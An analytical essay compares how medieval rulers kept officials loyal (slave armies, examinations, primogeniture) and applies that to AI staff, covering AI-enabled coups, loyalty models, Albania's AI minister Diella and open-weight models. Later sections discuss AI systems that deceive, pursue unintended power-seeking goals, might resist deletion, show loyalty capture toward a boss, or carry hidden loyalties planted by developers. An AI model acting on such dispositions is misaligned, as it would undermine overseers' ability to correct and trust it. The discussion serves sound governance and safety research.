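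The model's least realistic assumption is that a baron's chance of winning a revolt (π) stays fixed when the amount he has to lose (γ) changes. A baron with more land can feed more men and build a stronger castle, so his chance of winning should rise with what he has to lose. If it rises quickly enough, giving land to soldiers makes the ruler less safe. Medieval kings did face many baronial revolts. The model can still be right about Europe, but only if more land reduced lords' desire to revolt by enough to outweigh their better chance of winning.

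Blaydes and Chaney also tried their method on Japan, which developed something like feudalism without European influence. They found a break in emperors' tenures in 1142, about when those institutions appeared, and a long-run rise afterward. The result is statistically significant at the 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level. Japan is also an odd test of the theory, because regents, retired emperors and shoguns governed for most of the following centuries, and the reigning emperor had little power for a rival to seize.

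### Examinations and parliaments

Chinese emperors had no parliament and still reigned about as long as European kings, which is a problem for any theory that only limits on a ruler make him safe. According to the *Ruler Survival* website, rulers in both places reigned for an average of about 15 to 18 years between 1000 and 1800, while the average for Muslim rulers fell from about 16 years to 11. Over the same period, the chance that a ruler would lose his throne to members of the elite fell from 55 to 20 percent in China and from 46 to 30 percent in Europe. *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*, a blog essay on ruler tenure, puts the rate for Muslim rulers at almost 60 percent in the eighteenth century.

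Wang and Yang think examinations helped Chinese emperors stay in power, as parliaments helped European kings. They collected data on 4,119 rulers in 112 historical states across Eurasia, from the first century to the eighteenth, and recorded whether each ruler held at least one examination and whether he held at least one parliament. Rulers who held an examination stayed in power 4.8 years longer than those who didn't, and rulers who held a parliament stayed 4.9 years longer. Both were also associated with a lower yearly risk of being deposed, and the association was stronger for examinations.

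The panel also includes countries that borrowed examinations from China. Korea held them from 958 to 1894 and Vietnam from 1075 to 1913. Ryukyu, a kingdom in the islands south of Japan, began holding them in the fifteenth century. Japan tried them for a time before 1200 but gave them up. Average tenure in East Asia began to rise in the mid-ninth century. It climbed steeply under the Northern Song, who greatly expanded the examinations, and had passed the European average by the early twelfth century. It fell when foreign dynasties and then the Mongols took northern China, and rose again under the Ming.

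### Officials without weapons

Blaydes and Chaney attribute short reigns to soldiers recruited without local ties, while Wang and Yang attribute long reigns partly to officials who could not count on inheriting their posts. The two findings are compatible if the most important factors are where the recruits are and whether they have weapons.

In the loyalty condition, a sultan's slave soldiers had a high p because they lived beside him in the capital, knew one another well and were the best troops in the country. A Chinese magistrate had a p close to zero because he lived among strangers in a distant county with a few clerks and runners, and thousands of other men wanted his post. A European baron had weapons but also an estate to lose, and his allies might be several days' ride away.

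Huang and Yang report that Chinese rulers became more secure between the seventh and tenth centuries mainly because conflict within the elite declined, not because there were fewer popular revolts. Their study of Ming candidates suggests that the examinations could have continued to help rulers by keeping rich men out of the top places. Chen and colleagues find that officials became more exposed to purges, which would also make sense if the elite could not defend itself, though their dating of the change is open to dispute.

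Emperors had most reason to fear members of their own court. In *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China*, Chen and Lin (2026) counted 1,948 rulers of 448 states between 1046 BC and 1911 and found that 35.7 percent died by violence or forced suicide. Peasant uprisings caused only 1.4 percent of these deaths, while relatives, trusted ministers and invading armies caused the rest. There were 2.9 killings for every 100 years of rule, a rate generally higher than in Europe but lower than among Muslim sultans.

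The late Tang is a useful test of the idea that weapons mattered. In the ninth century most chief ministers were examination graduates, yet according to VoxChina, coups toppled five of the twelve emperors of the late Tang. Eunuchs commanded the palace army for most of that time, so an emperor who filled his ministries with unarmed graduates could still be overthrown by his guards.

It is less certain that Chinese reigns grew longer at all. Yasheng Huang's 2023 book reports that the average reign rose from 16 years before the Sui dynasty to 25 years afterward. The *Ruler Survival* website objects that this test has only 13 observations, one for each dynasty or period. The 361 years of division after the Han, with roughly 90 rulers, count as one observation, and so does the Qing dynasty, in which Kangxi and Qianlong reigned for 61 and 60 years. According to the website, Chen and Lin followed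 341 emperors individually and found large swings in reign length but no lasting rise. Depositions could still have become rarer without average reigns growing longer, because emperors who were safe from deposition could still die of disease.

### Long reigns and the chance to hold an examination

A problem with Wang and Yang's method is that rulers who stay in power longer have more time to hold an examination, so examinations and long rule would be correlated even if examinations had no effect on how long rulers lasted.

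Suppose a state holds an examination every three years, and half its rulers last one year while the other half last nineteen. All the long-lived rulers would hold at least one examination, but only a third of the short-lived ones would. Rulers who held one would then average 14.5 years, and rulers who held none would average one year. The real distortion must be far smaller, because most of the rulers who held no examination lived in states that never had any. But the estimated effect is only 4.8 years, so even a modest distortion could account for much of it.

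This problem may affect the parliament figure less. Wang and Yang took their dates for parliaments from Blaydes and Chaney, who recorded whether a parliament had met in a given century or half-century. If Wang and Yang kept that coding, every ruler who took the throne in a period when one met counts as having a parliament, however short his reign. The closeness of the two figures, 4.8 and 4.9 years, may therefore be a coincidence.

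Huang and Yang also report that rulers tended to last longer when the examinations were larger. This result partly avoids the problem, because the size of the examinations does not rise automatically with the length of a reign if we measure it by the average number of graduates per year, as Wang and Yang do. It could still be higher in peaceful reigns, since civil war both interrupts examinations and shortens reigns.

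Strong rulers may also have been the ones who could establish examinations. Wang and Yang themselves argue that both parliaments and the Keju became established only where the ruler was strong enough to make the elite take part. If so, the ruler's strength would explain both the institutions and the long reigns.

There is also less evidence than the count of 4,119 rulers implies, because only a handful of states adopted examinations, and all of them except China were copying China. Those other states shared Confucian ideas about obedience and had close dealings with the Chinese court, either of which might have helped their kings. The rebellion that destroyed the Tang aristocracy could also explain China's own improvement, since it came shortly before the Song expanded the examinations.

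### Armies inferred from the map

Blaydes and Chaney did not record what kind of soldiers each ruler used. They compared the reigns of Muslim and western European rulers and attributed the difference in length to slave armies. But many Muslim dynasties came to power with tribal forces. The Almohads, who ruled North Africa and southern Spain in the twelfth century, relied at first on Berber tribesmen. If the reigns of rulers like these were as short as those of the sultans of Cairo, slave soldiers would be a poor explanation.

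The Ottomans don't fit the theory well. Between 1451 and 1603, when they relied heavily on levied soldiers and palace servants, their sultans reigned for nearly 22 years on average, longer than most European kings and about four times the average in Cairo. Blaydes and Chaney's comparison stops at 1500, so it misses most of this period. The Ottomans had a slave army, but everyone also accepted that sultans could come from only one family. This suggests that agreement about who could rule mattered at least as much as who served in the army.

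The European half of the comparison relies on the term "feudalism", which historians have disputed for generations. Barendse, in *Military and Economic Transformations of the Ethnosphere*, traces part of the dispute to Marx and Engels, who made feudalism a stage that European societies had to pass through before a bourgeois revolution. Barendse considers the long argument over such stages sterile. *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy* nonetheless calls the divergence in reigns a simple and powerful finding. That seems right, because the reigns diverged whatever we call the arrangements behind them. The definition still matters for explaining the divergence, since "feudal" can describe both a king who depended on his barons' troops and one who hired most of his own.

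### Eldest sons

Western Europe also changed how it chose kings. In 1000 most European states either elected their rulers, usually from one royal family, or passed the throne to the late king's brother. By 1801 every surviving monarchy had adopted primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) used data on 961 monarchs in 42 states to test whether primogeniture made kings safer.

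They argue that a king without an heir has trouble keeping supporters as he ages, because nobody can promise them rewards after his death. But if he names an heir, he creates a rival with a motive to remove him. In their view, a young son solves both problems better than a brother does. The son gives the king's supporters someone to rally around, and he can wait for the throne, whereas a brother of nearly the same age may never reign if the king lives to be old.

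| | Eldest son | Election | Brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Average tenure in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age on taking the throne | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Deposed, by Kokkonen and Sundell's count | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Deposed, by Morby's count | 8% | 21% | 43% |

Some of the difference in tenure must come from age, since a man crowned at 26 can expect more years on the throne than a man crowned at 35. The deposition rates are better evidence that succession affected security. Kokkonen and Sundell also compared rulers of the same state under different succession rules, which excludes the effect of permanent differences between countries, and they took account of parliaments. They conclude that primogeniture lowered the risk of deposition. Their coding may exaggerate the benefit a little, because they counted a new succession law only once it had produced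 an heir who survived his first year. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarizes a later book by some of the same researchers, which covers 27 monarchies and finds that dynasties with primogeniture also lasted longer.

The last two rows of the table also matter for Blaydes and Chaney, because their data on depositions come from Morby. Morby generally does not count kings who were murdered or died in a civil war as deposed. Under elective monarchy, adding such cases and removing foreign conquests more than doubles the deposition rate. Murder was a common way to replace a sultan in Cairo, so the true gap between Europe and the Muslim world could be quite different from the one in the appendix.

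Heirs may also help explain China's long reigns. *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit* reports that Chinese emperors had an average of 7.57 spouses and 6.97 sons, and that over 80 percent had at least one son. European kings could have only one wife at a time and divorce was very hard, so many died without a surviving son. Chinese emperors also had more choice of heir, and only about 45 percent of those who left the throne to a son left it to the eldest. Chen and Lin find that rulers were less likely to die violently if they had named a successor, and more likely if they had begun their reign under a regency of ministers.

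Succession and recruitment are hard to separate in Cairo. A sultan's son usually lost the throne because his father's soldiers and rival commanders were stronger than he was, so the slave army was itself one reason the sultanate had no stable rule of inheritance. Comparing only states with equally stable successions would therefore leave out this part of the army's effect, but ignoring succession would mean attributing to the army some deaths and depositions that had other causes.

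### What a better test would need

A researcher would need to record who commanded the troops in the capital when each ruler took power, how those commanders had obtained their posts, and whether the state already held examinations. Using facts from the start of each reign would remove the advantage that long reigns have in Wang and Yang's panel. It would also allow comparison between Muslim rulers with slave armies and those with tribal ones. The researcher should treat murder, domestic overthrow and foreign conquest as separate outcomes, and should not count a king who died naturally at 40 as less secure than one who died naturally at 70.

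It would be harder to rule out that a ruler's strength explains both whom he recruited and what happened to him. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) offers a partial model. It covers 28 states over 800 years and uses monarchs' natural deaths to study the effects of succession. Plotters do not control when a king dies naturally, so a civil war that follows such a death is more likely to be a result of the succession than its cause. The study finds that successions greatly increased the risk of civil war, and that the risk fell sharply where hereditary monarchy replaced election. A similar comparison could test whether a sultan's natural death was more dangerous for his heir when slave soldiers held the capital.

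To test the effect of recruitment itself, we would need an event that changed a ruler's supply of recruits without otherwise affecting his strength, such as a distant war that closed a slave-trading route. We would also need to measure how long whole dynasties lasted, including those that bought soldiers or held examinations and collapsed within a generation. There may never be enough cases for a firm answer about examinations, because few states held them for long.

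## AI staff as perfect servants, or as an end to the need for servants

Sultans, emperors and party secretaries all had to recruit people, who grew old and usually wanted something for their children. AI staff are AI systems that do work for which a ruler would otherwise need officials, analysts, police or soldiers. They do not age or have children. Some researchers expect them to become the obedient servants that rulers have always wanted. Others expect rulers to need so few people that their recruitment methods will hardly matter.

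### Servants without estates or old age

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on the website of the research organization Forethought, argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of goals, and institutions that pursue them, for millions of years. A government could keep many digital copies of its AI systems, compare them regularly and replace any copy that had changed. The argument assumes that engineers can give the systems the intended goals in the first place and that no outside power can destroy the institution.

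Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar turned to the seizure of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson says in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025) that coup leaders have always needed the rest of society to go along with them, and that automated replacements for people would weaken this constraint. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a dictator already in power, who could build an army and police force of drones and robots that followed every order and put down any uprising.

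An AI staff would have great advantages over the mamluks or the janissaries. An AI system has no brothers to send for, as Salar did, and no son to enroll in the corps, so it has no reason to move the army's land into an endowment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system, while human expertise takes years to develop and can't be copied directly. They expect AI officials to appeal to states that prize control because the systems would not build power bases of their own or take bribes, though this forecast depends entirely on the systems being "successfully controlled".

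### Handing the staff to an heir

Al-Salih's mamluks killed his son, and later sultans in Cairo also had to fear the soldiers they inherited. A ruler with AI staff could instruct them to obey his successor, who would have an experienced government on his first day. The ruler could test copies of the staff in simulated successions beforehand.

Young heirs would benefit most from AI staff. In Cairo, they rarely kept the throne for long. AI staff could govern for a child of thirteen without trying to take the throne, which few human regents could promise.

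But if loyalty can pass to an heir, someone else can steal it. Suppose that AI staff, unlike al-Salih's mamluks, obey whoever holds a certain digital key. The heir then has a reason to get the key early, a danger that Kokkonen and Sundell saw in naming any heir who is old enough to rule. Every general and technician who can get near the key also has a reason to take it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways to take over an AI-controlled military, including political subversion, cyberattacks and instructions that insiders have planted.

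The ruler could make the staff obey him alone, but then they would have no master when he died. He could instead have the staff obey his heir once several trusted people confirmed his death, but those people could agree to declare him dead too soon. AI staff could therefore make succession much smoother than in Cairo, but only if the ruler solved the old problem of finding a few people he could trust.

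### A ruler who needs few people

Kulveit and colleagues think states serve their people partly because of elections, but perhaps more because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out the law. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse orders, overthrow the government or stand aside while others do.

If AI systems did most of the work, they would produce most of the taxable income. If they ran the police and the army, the government would no longer have to worry about what its soldiers' families thought. It could still hold elections, but it would lose less by ignoring the voters.

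von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of democracy. European rulers extended the vote largely because they needed something in return. They wanted mass armies and higher taxes, and employers wanted educated workers. Most universal suffrage laws in Europe passed around the time of major wars. von Knebel gives less weight to the fear of armed revolt, because democracy has little correlation with how many guns citizens own. Libyans had 15.5 guns per hundred people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air power to remove Muammar Gaddafi. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that industrial workers gained influence because they lived close together in cities and could stop production by striking.

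The same reasoning applies to officials. Chinese emperors read examination papers, and sultans bought boys from merchants, because they could not govern without staff. A ruler who could govern without staff would not need to stop ministers from promoting their nephews. He might even let their sons inherit their titles, since titles without power would not threaten him.

Oil states are the main existing evidence. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments with large oil revenues depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. These governments also spend the money on keeping elites and soldiers loyal. Oil revenue can therefore reduce a ruler's need for taxpayers, but no oil state shows that a ruler can do without an army.

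*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will be continuous. Unemployed citizens, frightened officials or a war could interrupt it. If automation stopped halfway, a ruler might have lost the support of the people he no longer employed while still depending on those who remained.

### Who would still need to be loyal?

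On the perfect-servant view, a ruler still governs through delegates and must make sure they are loyal, but the delegates are machines. On the view that AI ends the need for servants, the winning coalition of people shrinks until it hardly matters who belongs to it. The two views differ less than they seem to, because a ruler with no human staff would depend completely on his AI staff. They disagree about whether he would also depend on a few people.

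Needing fewer supporters makes recruitment less important only if the remaining supporters are easy to replace. Suppose a ruler needs 100 supporters and AI staff replace 95 of them. If any of 10,000 people could do the work of the remaining five, those five have very little power. But if they are the only people who can change the AI staff's instructions, each of them matters more than any of the original 100 did.

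Both forecasts could come true, one after the other. A ruler might first use AI to watch and replace disloyal officials, and only much later find that he could do without officials. Until then, he would still need to please many people, and they would have good reason to act against him before he finished replacing them, as the mamluks did with Turanshah.

### The loyalty condition for AI staff

As set out earlier, an official stays loyal if L ≥ pG + (1 − p)F. All four terms still apply to AI staff, even though they have no relatives to help them revolt, shelter them if the revolt fails or inherit what they win.

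| Term | For a human official | For AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| L, the value of staying loyal | Pay, rank, property, faith | Whatever dispositions training produced |
| p, the chance of success | Troops, comrades, relatives | Access to weapons, networks and government systems |
| G, the gain from success | Power and wealth, worth more with heirs | Any goal that more power would serve |
| F, what is left after failure | Usually death, unless someone offers refuge | Deletion or retraining, which may or may not count as a loss |

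Punishment is the hardest to carry over. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because nobody can usefully put an AI agent in prison. Suppose that a failed revolt costs the system nothing, so that F equals L. The condition becomes

L ≥ pG + (1 − p)L

For any chance of success above zero, this simplifies to

L ≥ G

The chance of success no longer affects the decision. The isolated servant in the earlier example had an L of 20, a G of 100 and a 5 percent chance of success. If failure left him with 20 instead of nothing, the average payoff of revolt would be 5 + 19, or 24, which is more than his L of 20, so he would revolt. A ruler who cannot punish his staff therefore cannot rely on keeping them weak, and needs staff for whom successful revolt would be no better than service.

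Training might produce such staff. They would be an improvement on Cyrus's eunuchs, who served the king because they needed his protection. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that self-interest is the main cause of disloyalty in human agents, and that evidence of it in current AI agents is only limited, though growing. It also warns that AI agents can deceive their users. A system could also end up with a goal that nobody intended and that more power would help it achieve. The threat of deletion might then deter it, because it could not achieve the goal if it were deleted.

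The ruler would still want a way to stop the staff if training had failed. A comment under *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the paper, points out that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to control it. Replacing soldiers with machines removes one possible source of revolt, along with the people who could fight the machines.

### Loyalty and competence

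In Egorov and Sonin's model, a dictator distrusts a clever vizier because the vizier can tell when a plot would succeed. If L is at least as great as G, a vizier would gain nothing from treason, however well the vizier could judge its odds, so the ruler can employ the cleverest one available. Zakharov's trade-off would also disappear if AI staff had no interest in working for the next ruler.

*Loyal Agents* (2026) gives this some support. It reports that training language models to protect the interests of the person they represented when dealing with another party did not lower their scores on mathematics or on understanding stories. Training on those subjects alone, however, produced no comparable gain in loyalty. A ruler therefore could not assume that a more capable system would be more loyal, but he would not have to accept a less capable one to get loyalty. The tests mostly concerned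 what a model should reveal or conceal, and did not examine whether it would stay loyal when offered power.

Political obedience may have greater drawbacks. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex interviewed Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, who study Chinese censorship. Chinese rules require companies to censor the models they offer in China. Pan was using the Chinese model DeepSeek to plan a visit to the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up, and the whole conversation vanished, including the ticket information she wanted.

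Roberts described a more serious problem, which the political scientist Eddie Yang has studied. A model learns to recognize forbidden opinions from examples, but censorship and fear leave it few examples. When people suddenly start writing what they think in a crisis, the model may fail to recognize the forbidden opinions. AI staff could therefore be loyal and excellent at chemistry but poor at detecting a revolt.

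AI systems may also be loyal to the wrong person. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight language models to advise a fictional company on whether to cut its spending. They told each model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and told them all to be objective. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the company was on course to beat this target by $40,000, and in the other half to miss it by $30,000. Cutting a $75,000 research program would close the gap.

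When the company was about to miss the target, models that reported to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, compared with 4.3 points for models that reported to the auditor. The 3.8-point difference is only weak evidence that the boss mattered (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test), though the result was clearer when So and Imas combined the auditor and the board. There was no such effect for spending that did not affect the bonus. A follow-up experiment with four of the models is more persuasive. The shortfall increased the cuts they recommended by 12.2 points when the bonus went to their own boss and by 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

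Three of the eight models showed no significant response when they reported to the chief executive. Most of the eight were small or old by late 2026, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in the best current systems. Still, a ruler who gave every minister an AI assistant would have reason to worry that the assistants would favor the ministers, much like the pages in an Ottoman vizier's household, who owed their careers to him.

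### Losing control without a revolt

The loyalty condition covers officials who rebel, but officials can also gain power by deciding what the ruler sees. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) gives two examples from Chinese history. In the late Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, and he later prosecuted those who said it was a deer. After that, the emperor could expect little honest advice. Under the Tang, eunuchs who carried urgent military orders gradually gained the authority to decide which reports the emperor read first.

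Niu thinks AI systems that search records, rank documents and draft decisions could gain similar influence without wanting power. A minister can sign a draft in a minute, but checking it against the original records might take days. After a few years of signing drafts without checking them, he may no longer know enough to object to what they say.

The historical examples are stronger evidence than Niu's statistics. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and digitized governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures than the growth of their AI industries would suggest. Niu suspects that these governments dealt with failures internally, out of public view, but they may simply have had fewer failures.

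### The official work AI can do now

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluator METR measured models by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in 50% of attempts. The best model in March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour, and the longest time horizon among models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Models have improved a great deal since then.

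Much of a government's work consists of short tasks, such as summarizing a case, checking an application or drafting a reply, and the strongest models can do a great deal of it. But METR's tasks were mostly in software, and a computer could score most of the results. No answer key exists for deciding which of two quarreling villages should get a well. A tax office also could not accept a system that got half its hardest cases wrong.

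Governments already use such systems for sensitive work. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude ran on classified American networks through partners including the software company Palantir, whose products help immigration officers track down migrants. According to an October 2025 Lawfare article, AI surveillance and policing are increasingly common in American cities. Albania gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025. In China, according to *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* in the July 2026 Journal of Democracy, the Communist Party has hired companies to watch online opinion. This has given the party information but also made it depend on people outside its ranks.

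These systems mostly find, sort and write things. They have changed the work of analysts and clerks much more than the work of officers who knock on doors.

### Arrests, taxes and armies

Jie Lian, a researcher at Harvard, calls this authoritarian AI's "last-mile problem" in an October 2026 article of that name in the Journal of Democracy. A camera can identify a protester, but someone still has to make the arrest, and that person can shirk, defect or disobey.

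Better prediction would not remove the problem, because every warning system makes mistakes. Lian explains in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that a regime can catch more of its opponents only by suspecting more innocent people. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of ten million are planning a revolt. A system that identifies 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will flag 990 plotters and 99,990 innocent people. The police would have to investigate about 100 people for every plotter they found, and would make many enemies in the process. A stricter system might flag only 1,000 innocent people but miss half the plotters.

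The usual reply is that machines will eventually make the arrests as well. In an essay that Truex quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that autocrats are limited by how cruel the people who carry out their orders are willing to be, and that AI would remove this limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise expects drones and robots to replace police and soldiers. AI systems would help to maintain the machines, and taxes would come from the companies that owned them.

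This reply is strongest for analysts, whose work AI can already do in large part, and weakest for people who work with their hands. We can learn little from METR's results about whether a robot could search an apartment building or repair a power line in a storm. For taxpayers, the reply's strength is somewhere in between. A state could live on the profits of automated companies, but the economy would have to change enormously first, which would give citizens time to respond. *Algorithmic A-Legality* expects large numbers of redundant and disaffected people to make that period dangerous for authoritarian governments.

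Researchers also disagree about how automated armies would affect coups. Von Knebel thinks they could make coups less likely, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says they could make them more likely. Both could be right because the two views concern different plotters. A general could not stage a coup without soldiers, but a technician with the right access to the automated systems might be able to.

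Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A similar rule for all military force could preserve an important check if many officers had to approve the use of force, since any of them could refuse. But one officer who approved a thousand targets a day would have little time to judge each one. The rule would also allow a dictator to command an army of drones by himself, because he is human.

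### What citizens and courts could gain

Roberts accepts that AI could reduce a government's dependence on human informants and censors, who have interests of their own. But she and Pan expect citizens to use the same technology and to adapt, as they did to online censorship. Pan recalls that social media, first seen as a tool of liberation, helped people organize but did not bring lasting democracy. She thinks AI could make surveillance harder as well as easier, because it produces far more text for the authorities to sort through. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, also reject the assumption that AI favors only autocracies.

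Citizens gain less if the government controls the models they use. Roberts points out that because only a few companies make the best models, China can more easily block foreign ones and censor its own. A dissident who asks a censored model for help may not get it, or may reveal himself to the government.

Courts and parliaments could use AI to check far more government decisions than their human staff can read, and they may need to. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that existing checks developed over centuries to work at human speed, and that leaders with vast AI workforces might get around them. For example, a court that takes two years to review an order could not restrain a government that issues a thousand orders a day.

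Judges also depend on other people to carry out their rulings. If the police were machines that obeyed only the president, no officer would have to choose between him and a court that ruled against him. But a state could instead build police systems that refused unlawful orders and obeyed the courts. The courts would then have more power over the president than they do when human officers fear for their jobs.

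## Whom would AI staff serve? Makers, operators and ties between models

Most rulers would have to get AI staff from someone else, and even a ruler with his own AI industry would need engineers to run them. People who forecast perfect AI servants, or rulers who hardly need servants, tend to assume that the AI staff would belong to the ruler. On a third view, a ruler with AI staff would be about as dependent as before, but on the people who train, host and update the models. Albania has run a small early trial of AI staff.

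### A minister without cousins

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI system that had started in January as a chatbot on the government's website. Rama promised that Diella would make public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, "100% incorruptible". He said it needed no pay and had no cousins, and that "cousins are a big issue in Albania", according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* (2025). Cyrus had picked eunuchs for much the same reason. Rama also said that Diella did not care if it got fired, according to Euronews Albania's summary of a radio interview.

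Rama meant this as praise, but a servant that the ruler cannot punish is also harder to control. In practice, Diella had no power to misuse. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the decree appointing the cabinet left Diella off the list of ministers and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, told DW that it was "just a chatbot". A month after the appointment, it was still answering simple questions on the website.

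In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital assistants, each of which would work for one of his party's lawmakers (IntelliNews, *Albania's AI minister 'pregnant' with 83 children, PM says*, 2025).

Charter97 cites a German Council on Foreign Relations analysis that credited Diella with making decisions about public contracts more efficient and impartial. That claim is hard to reconcile with the government's own statements. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that in September 2026 the economy minister said she hoped to bring AI into public procurement by autumn 2027. In November Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system and that Diella was "being prepared" to help with every stage of it. The government's summary of his speech, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit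 të Përqendruar*, adds that people will still make the decisions.

The opposition asked the Constitutional Court to annul the decrees behind the appointment. In October 2026 the court refused, partly because it found the challenged provisions had no legal effect of their own that it could review. It also said that using AI cannot create or transfer public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026).

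By then Diella's maker, the National Agency for the Information Society, was under investigation for corruption. The agency had built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging its tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director by August 2026 but had not yet indicted anyone. The allegedly rigged tenders did not include the work on Diella.

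*Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) reported in November that investigators had traced two payments of €250,000 to a firm linked to a brother of the former intelligence chief. They suspect that the money bought information and help for a businessman at the center of the case. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the prosecutors are right, Rama was correct that officials' relatives are a problem, but having an AI minister with no relatives did nothing to solve it.

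Nasha Niva's *In Albania, developers of the first virtual AI minister* summarizes a New York Times report in which experts wondered whether corrupt developers could have adjusted Diella to let dubious contracts through. Nobody has produced evidence that they did. Rama replied that the arrests showed his anti-corruption reforms were working. He had a point, but human prosecutors had built the case, and they were also investigating people close to him.

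### Developers, operators, suppliers and auditors

A ruler with AI staff would depend on several groups of people, who could harm him in different ways.

Developers train the model and can change its behavior with each update, though they probably do not want to take the ruler's place. A ruler who rents a model from a foreign company also depends on that company's government, which could order the company to end his access.

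Operators run the model from day to day. They host it, write its standing instructions, choose which records it can read, and can switch it off. A corrupt operator could remove complaints about a friend's company from the files the model reads, without changing the model itself. Operators work inside the ruler's own government, so they are the closest equivalent to the guards at Samarra.

Chip suppliers resemble the merchants who sold boys to the sultans of Cairo. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them, so nearly every government has to buy from abroad. If a supplier refused to sell, the harm would take time to appear, because the chips already installed would keep working.

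Auditors test the system and report what they find. They cannot give the staff orders, but a ruler who cannot judge the tests himself has to rely on their reports.

Old methods of controlling officials could help with the operators. Suppose that five technicians can each change the staff's instructions alone, and each has a 2 percent chance of taking a bribe in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 percent. If every change needs two technicians, at least two must take bribes, and the chance of that is about 0.4 percent. These figures assume that the technicians decide independently, but two brothers-in-law, or two friends from the same university, might well take the bribe together. A ruler with AI staff could therefore still want a rule of avoidance, but for a few dozen engineers instead of thousands of magistrates.

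Competition would also help. If five companies sold equally good models, none could demand much from the ruler, because each would be easy to replace, just as individual supporters are when the selectorate is large. But a government might need months to switch suppliers, which would be too slow for a ruler facing a coup, who could have only hours.

### Downloading a model

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without the maker's permission, and the maker cannot switch it off.

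A ruler who used open-weight models would give up a little quality. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long these models took to reach scores that closed ones had already achieved. By this measure, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the leading closed models on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

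Open models may be further behind closed ones than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, across 17 benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or the test's questions can end up in the training data. Even a ten-month gap would hardly matter to a tax office, but it would matter more to a ruler whose enemies were using the newest models to break into his systems.

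Hardware would not stop a government either. Wen Zhou (2026), writing for the Chinese site IT Home, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, far too much for a home graphics card. Five data-center chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each could just hold it. Most dissidents could not run even one copy, but a ministry could afford to run a few, though thousands would need far more hardware.

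A ruler who downloads a model no longer depends on its host, but he still depends on its maker. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi's ability to write working attacks on software before releasing it. Moonshot announced that change, but the download would also include any changes it had not announced. The ruler's engineers could retrain the model, but they would have to know what to look for, and he would have to trust them too. He would also depend on Moonshot or a rival to publish the next version.

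### Looking for a hidden loyalty

A hidden loyalty is a disposition in an AI system to serve someone's interests without its other users or overseers knowing. *AI-Enabled Coups* warned that a company's leaders or engineers could build one into a model, and that the model might pass it on when it helped train its successors.

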